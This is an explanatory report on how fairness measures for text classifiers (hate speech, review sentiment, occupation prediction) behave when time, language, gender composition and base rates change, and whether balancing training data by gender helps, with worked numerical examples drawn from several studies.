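# Fairness of text classifiers when time, language and gender composition change, and whether balanced data helps

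## Text classifiers, demographic groups and the ways data can change

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories: hateful or harmless, favourable or unfavourable, a nurse's biography or a surgeon's. Websites use them to filter comments, and recruiters can use them to search online profiles. Group fairness requires a classifier's outputs or errors to be similar across demographic groups, such as women and men. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the protected attribute, which here is mostly the recorded gender of a text's author.

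Researchers usually measure fairness on a test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training texts. In practice, people use classifiers on newer texts, texts in other languages, and texts from a different mix of people. A classifier that made equally many errors for women and men on the test set may not do so on these texts. A common proposal is to balance the training data by gender, but "balanced" can mean several things, with different consequences.

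### From a text to a predicted label

Building a classifier starts with labelled texts, such as tweets that annotators have marked as hateful or not, or reviews with star ratings. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual two-part design. An encoder h turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), and a classifier c turns those numbers into a predicted label, c(h(x)).

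A very simple encoder is the "bag of words", which gives every word in the vocabulary its own place in the list, with a 1 if the text contains the word and a 0 if not. Neural encoders give shorter lists in which no single number stands for a word. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) used a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, that gives 768 numbers per text. DeepMoji, an encoder trained to guess the right emoji for a sentence, gives 2,304.

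Training adjusts the classifier, and often the encoder too, so as to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predicted probability of the correct label shrinks. The loss is an average over all training texts, so it matters how many texts each group contributes. Han, Baldwin and Cohn write it as a sum over every combination of label y and group g:

L = Σ (n(y,g) / n) × L(y,g)

Here n is the number of training texts, n(y,g) is the number with label y from group g, and L(y,g) is the average loss on those texts. If cheerful tweets by men make up 40% of the data and cheerful tweets by women make up 10%, the average loss on the men's tweets gets four times the weight.

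Gender can affect the encoder's output even when the input has no gender field. Elazar and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the gender of Twitter users from their tweets, and it was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier trained for another task has access to the same cues, and will learn to use them if they correlate with its labels.

### Authors and the people they write about

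*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explicit bias, which affects people mentioned in a text, from implicit bias, which affects the people who wrote it. The paper illustrates implicit bias with two nearly identical positive messages from guests looking forward to a visit. One uses "Yes" and "going", and the other uses "Yup" and "goin", which the researchers associate with African American writers. A neural sentiment classifier labelled the first message positive and the second negative.

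Researchers can test whether a classifier treats people mentioned in a text fairly by changing the identity term and leaving everything else alone. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets of this kind, in which a sentence about a Black woman should get the same sentiment score as the same sentence about a white man. This test doesn't work for an author's gender, which seldom appears as a word that could be swapped and shows, if at all, in small differences of vocabulary, style and topic. Researchers therefore need real texts with a record of who wrote them, and they have to compare errors on women's texts with errors on men's. Because the texts themselves differ, some of the difference in errors may come from one group's texts being harder to classify.

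*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. Most of the evidence on time, language and gender composition concerns the gender of the speaker, meaning the text's author.

### Error rates and fairness measures

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 tweets by women and 1,000 by men for hate speech. "Positive" means hateful. The numbers are invented.

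| | Women, flagged | Women, not flagged | Men, flagged | Men, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 150 | 50 | 320 | 80 |
| Not hateful | 80 | 720 | 90 | 510 |

The base rate, the share of a group's texts whose true label is positive, is 20% for women and 40% for men. From the same eight numbers one can compute all the usual rates:

| Rate | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: harmless tweets wrongly flagged | 80/800 = 10% | 90/600 = 15% | 5 points |
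| False negative rate: hateful tweets missed | 50/200 = 25% | 80/400 = 20% | 5 points |
| True positive rate: hateful tweets caught | 150/200 = 75% | 320/400 = 80% | 5 points |
| Share of all tweets flagged | 230/1,000 = 23% | 410/1,000 = 41% | 18 points |
| Share of flags that are correct | 150/230 = 65.2% | 320/410 = 78.0% | 12.8 points |

A gap is the absolute difference in one of these rates between two groups. Each fairness criterion requires certain gaps to be zero.

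Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the classifier in the example misses both by five points. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions, whatever the true labels. The classifier misses it by 18 points, but a perfect classifier would miss it by 20, because it would flag 20% of the women's tweets and 40% of the men's. Predictive parity requires that a flag be equally likely to be correct in both groups. In the example, women's harmless tweets are flagged less often than men's, yet a flag on a woman's tweet is more likely to be wrong. This is because a smaller share of the women's tweets is hateful, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags on them.

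Studies of multilingual data mostly report another measure, the equality difference. It is the sum, over groups, of the absolute difference between the group's rate and the overall rate. For false positives:

|FPR(women) − FPR(all)| + |FPR(men) − FPR(all)|

The overall false positive rate in the example is 170/1,400, or 12.1%, so the equality difference is 2.1 + 2.9 = 5 points. The overall false negative rate is 130/600, or 21.7%, so the equality difference is 3.3 + 1.7 = 5 points. With two groups and two labels, the equality difference always equals the gap between the group rates. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two group rates and lies between them, so their distances from it add up to the gap. This no longer holds with three or more groups.

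*Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification* (Huang, 2022) and *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) add the equality differences for false positives and false negatives and call the sum "Fair". Lower scores are better, despite the name. The invented classifier would score 10 points. If the labels are star ratings from one to five instead of two categories, each rating has its own false positive and false negative rate, and the score also depends on how one combines them.

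For tasks with many labels, such as predicting an occupation, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, treat each label in turn as the positive one and take the gap in true positive rates. They then combine the gaps of all C labels into a root mean square:

GAP = √( (1/C) × Σ gap(y)² )

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one occupation with a gap of 30 points adds as much to the sum as nine occupations with gaps of 10. In the hate-speech example, both labels have gaps of 5 points, so GAP is also 5.

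No single fairness measure suits every use, because the errors that do harm vary. Removing a harmless tweet is a false positive that hurts its author, while a recruiting tool that fails to recognise a surgeon's profession hurts the surgeon through a false negative. The measures also respond differently when the data change, mainly because some depend on the base rate.

### Time, language and gender composition

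Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on (the source data) and the data it is used on (the target data). Three kinds of shift matter here.

Over time, people take up new words and drop old ones, and the share of each label can drift. A change of language replaces nearly the whole vocabulary and can change how gender shows in a text. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, give the example of Spanish, which has gender-dependent nouns, unlike English. They also point out that Portuguese differs in word use and grammar between Brazil and Portugal, so a shift can occur even between texts labelled as the same language. The third change is in gender composition. For example, women may have written half of the source texts but only 30% of the target texts. This is a demographic shift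 if only the proportions change and the texts within each group stay the same.

In real data, several things usually change at once. In the Trustpilot reviews that Huang used, the share written by women is 39.8% in English and 47.5% in Danish, and the share that are favourable is 93.0% in English and 88.6% in Danish. A difference in fairness scores between the two languages could therefore reflect the language, the gender composition or the share of favourable reviews. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, suggested that apparent differences between kinds of text, such as newswire and social media, may sometimes be secondary to differences in who is writing.

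Domain adaptation means making a classifier trained on source data work better on target data. A domain is a body of texts with its own distribution, and researchers choose what counts as one. Liu, Han and Huang treat periods of time as domains and adapt from older reviews to newer ones. Huang treats women's and men's texts as two domains within the same training set, hoping to separate patterns that hold for everyone from those that hold for one gender. Target data often lack correct labels, for example because nobody has annotated the newest texts yet, so many methods use labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts.

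### Three kinds of balance

"Balanced by gender" most naturally means equal numbers of texts by women and by men in the whole dataset. This is marginal balance. It says nothing about which labels those texts carry. Elazar and Goldberg show how much that can matter with a setup in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones. For 1,000 tweets it looks like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
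|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tweets | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Negative tweets | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The dataset is exactly half female and exactly half positive, but it has a strong label–group correlation, meaning that some labels occur more often with one group. The correlation coefficient between gender and label is 0.6. A rule that guessed "positive" for every man and "negative" for every woman, without using the text of the tweets, would be right 800 times out of 1,000, but it would misclassify every positive tweet by a woman and every negative tweet by a man. A classifier that can detect even faint traces of gender in the text can gain accuracy by moving towards that rule.

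Conditional balance rules this out by requiring equal numbers from each group within every label. A set of 900 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews meets this requirement if women wrote 450 of the favourable ones and 50 of the unfavourable ones. Joint balance also requires equal numbers for each label, so a set of 1,000 reviews would have 250 for each of the four combinations of group and label.

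In the notation of Han, Baldwin and Cohn, marginal balance makes p(g) uniform, conditional balance makes p(g|y) uniform for every label y, and joint balance makes p(g,y) uniform. Joint balance implies conditional balance, which implies marginal balance, because a group that makes up half of the examples with each label also makes up half of all examples. The table shows that marginal balance does not imply conditional balance. When the labels are equally common, as in the table, conditional and joint balance are equivalent.

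Balance is also different from the absence of correlation. If women wrote 30% of the favourable reviews and 30% of the unfavourable ones, gender and label would be uncorrelated, but the data would have none of the three kinds of balance.

Two common ways to balance data are downsampling, which discards texts from the larger cells, and reweighting, which makes each text in the smaller cells count for more during training. Downsampling can discard much of the data. Balancing the table above within each label would require cutting every cell to 100 tweets, which removes 600 of the 1,000.

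### Four datasets and where their group labels come from

Most of the evidence rests on two multilingual collections with a gender label for each author, and on two English ones that researchers use to compare ways of reducing bias. The multilingual collections, as Huang prepared them, look like this:

| Collection | Language | Texts | By women | Positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot (favourable review) | English | 358,219 | 39.8% | 93.0% |
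| | French | 324,358 | 42.9% | 93.1% |
| | German | 115,367 | 43.0% | 92.8% |
| | Danish | 882,080 | 47.5% | 88.6% |
| Twitter (hate speech) | English | 44,253 | 49.8% | 35.5% |
| | Spanish | 4,831 | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| | Italian | 2,361 | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| | Portuguese | 1,852 | 55.4% | 22.2% |

Trustpilot is a Danish website where customers rate companies from one to five stars and write reviews. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard introduced these reviews as research material in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* because the user profiles contain information about the writers. Huang dropped the three-star reviews and grouped the rest as favourable or unfavourable. Liu, Han and Huang kept all five ratings and used smaller sets, ranging from 24,434 reviews in French to 467,215 in Danish. The Danish reviews run from 2007 to 2014 and the others from 2011 to 2014.

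Gender is an optional profile field on Trustpilot, so some labels are declared and researchers guessed others from first names. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) describe the rule in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*. If a name appears at least three times in the data and belongs to one gender at least 95% of the time, every user with that name and no stated gender gets that gender. They applied the rule separately to each language because a name's usual gender can differ between languages, as with Angel, which is a man's name in Spanish and a woman's in English. On average the rule doubled the gender information, which would make about half the labels guesses. Coverage still ranged from 47% of users in Germany to 87% in Denmark. Huang and Liu and colleagues do not separate declared genders from guessed ones, so it's unclear how many of each their experiments used.

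Gender and rating are correlated on such sites. Hovy found that men on Trustpilot gave somewhat more negative and fewer positive ratings than women, and Bayerl (2024), in *Gender rating gap in online review*, found the same tendency in 1.2 billion observations from five platforms. The topics men and women review differ more sharply. In Hovy's data, the most common category was pets for women and computers and accessories for men. A classifier trained on these reviews can therefore learn a correlation between label and group, though a much weaker one than in the 80/20 table.

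To build the multilingual Twitter corpus, Huang, Xing and colleagues asked for 16 published hate-speech datasets, obtained seven, and reduced their labels to hateful or not hateful. The corpus includes 10,919 Polish tweets, but these come from only 86 accounts, and Huang's later study leaves them out.

All the gender labels in the dataset are inferred. The researchers ran each user's profile photo through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and recorded its guess of male or female. They used photos rather than text because, if gender is guessed from the tweets, differences in a classifier's errors on those same tweets may come from the wording that produced the guess. To check the labels, they had three crowd workers judge 50 users per language. Agreement with Face++ ranged from 90% in Spanish to 98% in Italian and Polish. With 50 users, a single disagreement changes that figure by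 two percentage points, and the crowd workers were also guessing from the photo.

Wrong group labels tend to hide unfairness. If two groups are equally large and a share e of each is mislabeled, then a share e of each recorded group belongs to the other group. The measured gap is then (1 − 2e) times the true gap, provided the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If 90% of the group labels are correct, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

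Test set size is a more serious concern for the languages with smaller corpora. Huang tested on a random tenth of each corpus, which for Portuguese is about 185 tweets, including about 41 hateful ones. Splitting these between women and men leaves around 20 hateful tweets per group, so one more or one fewer missed tweet changes a group's false negative rate by about five percentage points.

**Moji.** The Moji data are English tweets labelled happy or sad according to an emoji that the researchers then removed from the text. The protected attribute is dialect, not gender. Each tweet is labelled as closer to African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE), which studies often treat as a stand-in for the author's race. The dialect labels go back to *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected 59.2 million tweets with a recorded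 US location and matched each to census figures for its neighbourhood. They then used a statistical model to combine these figures with the words of the tweets.

These labels are thus inferred partly from the text itself, which Huang, Xing and colleagues tried to avoid. Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case because the language reveals the group so readily. Blodgett and colleagues caution that not all African Americans speak AAE and that not all AAE speakers are African American.

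The Moji training set in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* has 100,000 tweets: 40% happy and AAE, 10% happy and SAE, 10% sad and AAE, and 40% sad and SAE. This is the same 80/20 split as in the table, with dialect in place of gender. The test set of 8,000 tweets is jointly balanced, so a classifier that relies on the correlation between dialect and sentiment gets no benefit from it there. Results on Moji are good evidence about correlation in general but only indirect evidence about gender.

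For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from web pages archived between 2014 and 2018 by looking for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations the person has from the biography without its opening sentence. Professors are the most common, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the least common, with 1,406.

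De-Arteaga and colleagues infer gender from the pronouns. They call it "(likely) self-identified" because people often write their own professional biographies in the third person, but the researchers can't be sure who wrote any given text. Bios falls between the two kinds of fairness because the label describes the person the text is about, who may or may not be its author. Unlike a tweet, a biography states gender openly unless someone deletes the names and pronouns first.

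In Bios, occupation labels naturally correlate with gender. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that 87% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. Equalising the total numbers of women and men in the dataset would leave most of this correlation in place.

All three gender-labelled collections record gender as one of two values. On Trustpilot, a reviewer who deliberately left the gender field empty may still be assigned a gender based on their first name, while one with a rare or ambiguous name is dropped from the data. The Twitter labels were inferred from faces by software, and the result may not match how the user identifies. Bios has no category for people who go by "they". De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions", and Huang leaves non-binary genders to future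 work. Elazar and Goldberg defend the simplification by arguing that many real decisions still depend on binary categories. Larson, writing on gender as a variable in language research, treats assigning people to such categories as an ethical choice that researchers should attend to.

The defence is reasonable if the question is whether a system treats people whom others perceive as women worse than those they perceive as men. But a gap of zero between those two groups doesn't show how often the system makes errors for anyone else.

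## Which fairness measures hold and which move when the data change

A classifier's error rates can change without retraining when the texts it classifies change. Some changes in the texts leave every gap between women and men the same, some affect one fairness measure but not another, and some can affect all of them. The results below are for a fixed classifier, not one retrained on new data.

### Changes in group composition

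A pure demographic shift changes only the proportions of the groups, so the rates computed within each group, and the gaps between groups in those rates, stay the same apart from chance variation. These rates include the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the share of texts flagged and the share of flags that are correct.

The invented hate-speech classifier wrongly flags 10% of women's harmless tweets and 15% of men's. Suppose women write 600 of the 2,000 tweets instead of 1,000, and 80% of theirs are still harmless. The classifier then wrongly flags 48 of women's 480 harmless tweets and 126 of men's 840. The rates for women and men are still 10% and 15%, but the overall false positive rate rises from 12.1% to 13.2% because men now write more of the tweets.

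The equality difference is computed from the overall rate, but with two groups it always equals the gap, so it doesn't move either. To see how composition cancels out, let a and b be the two groups' rates, and let w be the first group's share of the texts that count towards the rate (for false positives, the truly negative texts). Then:

overall rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

|a − overall rate| = (1 − w) × |a − b|

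|b − overall rate| = w × |a − b|

The last two lines add up to |a − b|, which doesn't depend on w. In the example, the distances from the overall rate change from 2.1 and 2.9 points to 3.2 and 1.8, but their sum is still 5. This is true whatever the reason w changed, including a change in base rates. In the multilingual hate-speech corpus, women wrote a much smaller share of the Italian tweets than of the Portuguese ones, but that difference in the test data can't by itself make Huang's "Fair" score higher for one language than for the other.

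This only works if the two groups make up the whole test set. Suppose authors of unknown gender wrote a third of the harmless tweets, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of those. If women and men wrote equal shares of the rest, the overall rate is 18.3%. The distances of the women's and men's rates from the overall rate then add up to 11.7 points, more than twice the actual gap between women and men.

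It also fails with three or more groups. With three, the overall rate lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest group rate, so the distances of those two groups add up to the range between them. The middle group then adds its own distance from the overall rate, which depends on composition. For groups with false positive rates of 5%, 10% and 20%:

| Shares of the three groups | Overall rate | Equality difference |
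|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 10.5% | 15.5 points |
| One third each | 11.7% | 16.7 points |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 17.5% | 22.5 points |

The classifier makes the same errors in each row, but its score worsens by seven points from the top row to the bottom. With more than two groups, it is safer to report each group's rate or the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, September 2026) proposes a definition of fairness based on varying one group's share of the data from 0 to 1 while keeping each group's data the same. A classifier is fair if its overall rate, such as the share of positive predictions, doesn't change. If the classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall share of positive predictions falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the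 second group grows. This 40-point fall equals the demographic parity gap. Varying the groups' shares among the truly positive examples gives the gap in true positive rates in the same way.

Under this definition, the gap also measures how much the overall rate moves when composition changes. With a gap of 40 points, every 10-point change in composition moves the overall rate by 4 points. Taturyan and colleagues also want the overall rate to stay near a chosen level. Their method mixes predictors, including 30 logistic regressions, each trained on data reweighted to a different composition. They trained it on census records from California and tested it on 11 other states, where its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the chosen level than that of any competing method. The rate still varied somewhat between states because they differ in more than racial composition. On the older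 Adult income dataset, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors when it enforced demographic parity.

Pure demographic shifts are probably rare. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, write that most shifts in practice are compound, with several parts of the distribution changing at once. For instance, if a website attracts more women, the newcomers may write about different things from the women already there.

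### Changes in base rates

Suppose a larger share of men's tweets is hateful than before, but both their hateful and their harmless tweets read the same as they used to. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this case, where base rates change within groups but the distribution of texts for a given label and group does not. Their example is a hospital that trained a risk model on patients from 2019 and still uses it in 2023, after the disease has become more common in one demographic group.

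The false positive rate for men is the chance that the classifier flags a harmless tweet by a man. It depends on the classifier and on what men's harmless tweets look like, and neither has changed. The same goes for the true positive rate. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the source data therefore also satisfies it on the target data, and if it misses by five points, the gap stays the same.

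Demographic parity has no such protection. The share of a group's texts that the classifier marks as positive, often called the acceptance rate, mixes the two error rates according to the base rate:

acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

= FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates. The acceptance rate is a straight line in the base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. The share of positive predictions that are correct, also known as precision, follows a curve:

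precision = (base rate × TPR) / (acceptance rate)

Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups:

| Base rate | Acceptance rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

If both groups start with a base rate of 0.3, the classifier satisfies equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity. If one group's base rate then rises to 0.5, its acceptance rate rises from 0.31 to 0.45 and its precision from 0.77 to 0.89. Equalized odds still holds exactly, but the demographic parity gap is now 14 points and the predictive parity gap is about 12. The accuracy gap is only two points.

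Each 0.2 rise in the base rate adds 14 points to the acceptance rate, whatever the starting base rate. Precision rises 30 points when the base rate goes from 0.1 to 0.3, but only 6 points when it goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The same drift in base rates can therefore affect predictive parity much more when the positive label is rare than when it is common.

On Trustpilot, 93.0% of the English reviews and 88.6% of the Danish ones have the positive label. With the same error rates as in the table, 99% of the reviews marked positive would be marked correctly at the English base rate and 98% at the Danish one. Of the reviews marked negative, 25% would be marked correctly at the English base rate and 37% at the Danish one. Someone using the classifier to find unhappy customers would notice this large change, but predictive parity is usually calculated only from positive predictions and would not show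 it.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can seldom keep demographic parity when base rates change. Suppose it satisfies demographic parity under one pair of base rates and again under another pair. Then either its true and false positive rates are equal in both groups, which makes it no better than guessing, or the changes in the base rates satisfy this condition:

(change in group 1) / (change in group 2) = (TPR₂ − FPR₂) / (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

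If two groups' acceptance rates are equal both before and after the data change, they must have changed by the same amount. Each group's acceptance rate changes by the change in its base rate times its TPR − FPR, so this product must be the same for both groups. If only one group's base rate changes, parity holds only if the classifier is no better than guessing for that group (TPR = FPR).

In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.7 for both groups, so a rise of 0.2 in one base rate would require the same rise in the other. Equal percentage growth is generally not enough, although a remark in the paper suggests that it is. Say one group has a base rate of 0.2, a true positive rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.17, and the other has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Both acceptance rates are 0.31. If both base rates grow by half, the acceptance rates become 0.38 and 0.415.

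Asiaee and Aryan describe the corresponding condition for predictive parity only as a nonlinear constraint, but it is simple when written in odds. The number of correct flags per false flag equals the odds of the positive label, base rate / (1 − base rate), times TPR/FPR. If precision was equal across groups before the change, it stays equal only if the odds change by the same factor in both groups.

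In a simulation by the same researchers, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 3 points however far they moved the base rates, while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to over 20 points. They kept the distribution of features fixed for each combination of label and group, so the result confirms the formulas but doesn't show that real data behave this way.

Choosing a new decision threshold for each group can restore demographic parity, but it can also undo equalized odds. Asiaee and Aryan set the thresholds using base rates estimated from unlabelled target data. When the groups' base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 were swapped, their method cut the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The equalized-odds gap, which the shift had not changed, rose from 2.9 points to 15.2.

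### Bounds for limited shifts

Often nobody knows exactly how the data will change, but it may be reasonable to assume that they won't change by more than a certain amount. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, work out how large a fairness gap can become under such limits. If only base rates change, by at most B₁ in one group and B₂ in the other, then for demographic parity:

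target gap ≤ source gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

In the example above, the source gap is zero and only one base rate moves, by 0.2. The bound is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which equals the gap that appeared. If both base rates can move by 0.2, the bound doubles to 0.28. The gap reaches 0.28 if they move in opposite directions and stays at zero if they both rise by 0.2.

The bound implies that demographic parity can change more for a good classifier when base rates shift, because its high true positive rate and low false positive rate make its acceptance rates depend strongly on base rates. A classifier that guesses at random keeps its demographic parity under the same shift. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer. It applies only to demographic parity, since equalized odds doesn't change under this kind of shift.

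They also treat covariate shift, where some kinds of text become more common and others less so, but any given text by a member of a given group would still get the same label. For each group, their bound on the demographic parity gap grows by

√( β × (1 − β) × V )

where β is the group's acceptance rate on the source data. V measures how far the texts have shifted: for every source text one divides its probability in the target data by its probability in the source data, and V is the variance of these ratios. Suppose half of each group's texts become 1.5 times as common and the other half become half as common. Then V is 0.25. With acceptance rates of 0.31, each group adds 23 points, so even if the source gap was zero, the target gap could be up to 46 points as far as the bound is concerned. That is too loose to be of much use.

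Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of high earners within a state shifted far more than the other variables. For this shift, the base-rate bound overestimated the change in demographic parity but was of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the other variables shifted more, and the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some decision thresholds.

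### Why new words and new languages leave nothing protected

Census records have the same columns every year, but texts from a later year contain new words, and texts in another language share hardly any words with the original texts. The invariance of equalized odds requires that women's hateful tweets have the same distribution in the source and target data, and likewise for every other combination of label and group. New vocabulary breaks this assumption. Once true and false positive rates can change within groups, every measure that depends on them can also change, including demographic parity and predictive parity.

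The equalized-odds gap can change even when the tweets contain no new words. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless tweets that quote an insult to complain about it, but only 5% of other harmless tweets. If one in ten harmless tweets by both men and women quotes an insult, the false positive rate is 8.5% for both groups. If women start to complain about insults more often, so that three in ten of their harmless tweets quote one, their rate rises to 15.5% while the men's stays at 8.5%. This creates an equalized-odds gap of seven percentage points, although the classifier, the base rates and the correct label for each tweet have not changed.

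When the vocabulary changes, the error rates may go up or down. The gap between women and men grows, shrinks or stays the same depending on whose texts change more in ways that affect the classifier. If a new insult spreads equally among women and men, the classifier may miss more hateful tweets from both and keep the same gap. We can't determine from theory which will happen. The bound for covariate shift doesn't help either, because its ratio is undefined for texts with zero probability in the source data, which include almost every text after a change of language.

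The classifier's only input is the numbers that the encoder produces. If a multilingual encoder gave a Spanish tweet and its English translation the same numbers, the assumption could hold for those numbers even though it fails for the words. Error rates would then stay the same across languages, as they do when only base rates change. How close real encoders come to this has to be measured.

Differences in labelling can also affect measured fairness. The hate-speech tweets in different languages come from separate published datasets, whose annotators may have used different standards for what counts as hateful. Barrainkua and colleagues call a change in the label of a given text a concept shift. Such a shift changes the measured error rates even if the classifier's outputs stay the same, and it can change the gap between groups if the texts whose labels change come more often from one group.

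Without labels for the target data, it's easy to mistake changed wording for a changed base rate. One of the two options Asiaee and Aryan use to estimate a new base rate is to take the error rates from the source data and solve the acceptance-rate equation for the base rate. Suppose the base rate stays at 0.3 and the false positive rate at 0.1, but new slang lowers the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.6. The acceptance rate falls from 0.31 to 0.25. The estimated base rate is then (0.25 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 0.21, and anyone relying on it would conclude that hateful tweets have become rarer, when the classifier is missing more of them. If this happens in only one group, thresholds based on the estimates will be wrong for that group. The safest way to distinguish the two cases is to label a sample of target texts.

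### Enforcing fairness during training

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) study shifts that change how much each group contributes to the data but not how well a given classifier does within each group. A classifier that is fair before such a shift stays fair after it. The paper examines whether enforcing fairness also improves overall performance on the target data.

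They begin with risk parity, which requires the average loss to be equal across groups. Take the error rate as the loss, and suppose that ordinary training gives a classifier with 10% errors for the majority group and 30% for the minority, while training with the constraint gives 18% for both. On target data where the majority makes up 90%, the ordinary classifier is right more often, with 12% errors against 18%. If both groups make up half, it has 20% errors and the fair one does better. Their theorem puts the break-even point at

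majority share = (R₀ − r) / (R₀ − R₁)

where R₀ and R₁ are the ordinary classifier's losses for the minority and the majority, and r is the fair classifier's loss. In this example the break-even point is 60%. Enforcing fairness helps on the target data if the majority's share there is smaller than that, and harms if it is larger.

Maity and colleagues also study a constraint close to equalized odds, which requires equal losses across groups within each label. Enforcing it can correct for even a very large imbalance in the training data, but only under strict conditions. The best possible classifier for the target data must satisfy the constraint. If it does, it is enough that the training and target data have the same overall share of each label and differ only in how each label's examples divide between the groups, though this second condition is not strictly necessary.

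In their simulation, each of the four combinations of group and label made up 25% of the target data, while in the training data one group's share of each combination fell as low as 1%. The fair classifier's accuracy on the target data stayed nearly constant however rare the group was in training. With the group at 1%, the ordinary classifier misclassified every example in one combination, and its accuracy was only about 75%.

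The gain was much smaller on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. Over 100 random splits, the fair classifier averaged 65.2% accuracy on target data with equal numbers from four groups defined by gender and race, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary classifier. On test data with the original proportions, the fair classifier was slightly less accurate, at 66.0% compared with 66.8%. These experiments support enforcing fairness when the target data are known to be better balanced than the training data. They don't cover newer texts or other languages, where the same classifier may perform differently within each group.

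### How much of a gap is chance

Even when a gap stays the same in theory, two test sets will give somewhat different values for it. The size of this variation depends mostly on the smaller group. If the two groups' rates are p₁ and p₂, computed on n₁ and n₂ texts, the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The measured difference will be within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For acceptance rates, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of texts in the two groups. For false positive rates they include only the truly negative texts, and for false negative rates only the truly positive ones, so error-rate gaps are often noisier than one would expect from the total size of the test set.

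In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (October 2026) tested whether a debiasing method reduced gaps in predictions of which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerned. They pre-registered a reduction of 0.05 in the demographic parity gap as the smallest change that would matter in practice. Their gender gap is not between women and men but between the 931 test documents that contain at least one gendered word, such as "she", "he" or "husband", and the 69 that contain none.

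If the classifier marks about half the documents in each group as positive, the standard error of one gap is √(0.25/931 + 0.25/69), or 0.062. This is larger than the change they were looking for, and nearly all of it comes from the group with 69 documents. With 500 documents in each group, it would be 0.032. The published results fit this calculation. For Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, the ordinary model had a gap of 0.318 with a 95% interval from 0.199 to 0.430, which implies a standard error of about 0.059.

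The comparison between the two models is more precise than this suggests, because El Kacemi and colleagues scored both on the same documents. If the 69 documents happen to include many that any model would mark as positive, both models' gaps shift together and the difference between them hardly changes. Only documents on which the models disagree contribute to that difference. If the models disagree on a tenth of the documents in each group, the standard error of the change in the gap is about √(0.1/931 + 0.1/69), or 0.039. For Article 6, the measured gap fell by 0.023, with an interval from a fall of 0.100 to a rise of 0.050. That interval implies a standard error of 0.038, compared with about 0.085 if the models had been scored on two separate sets of documents of this size.

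El Kacemi and colleagues treat seven articles as having enough positive cases for reliable results. In the training run for which they published these intervals, the data rule out a reduction of 0.05 in the gender gap for five of the seven, but not for Articles 5 and 6. So the comparison is still informative for most of these articles, despite the noise in a single gap.

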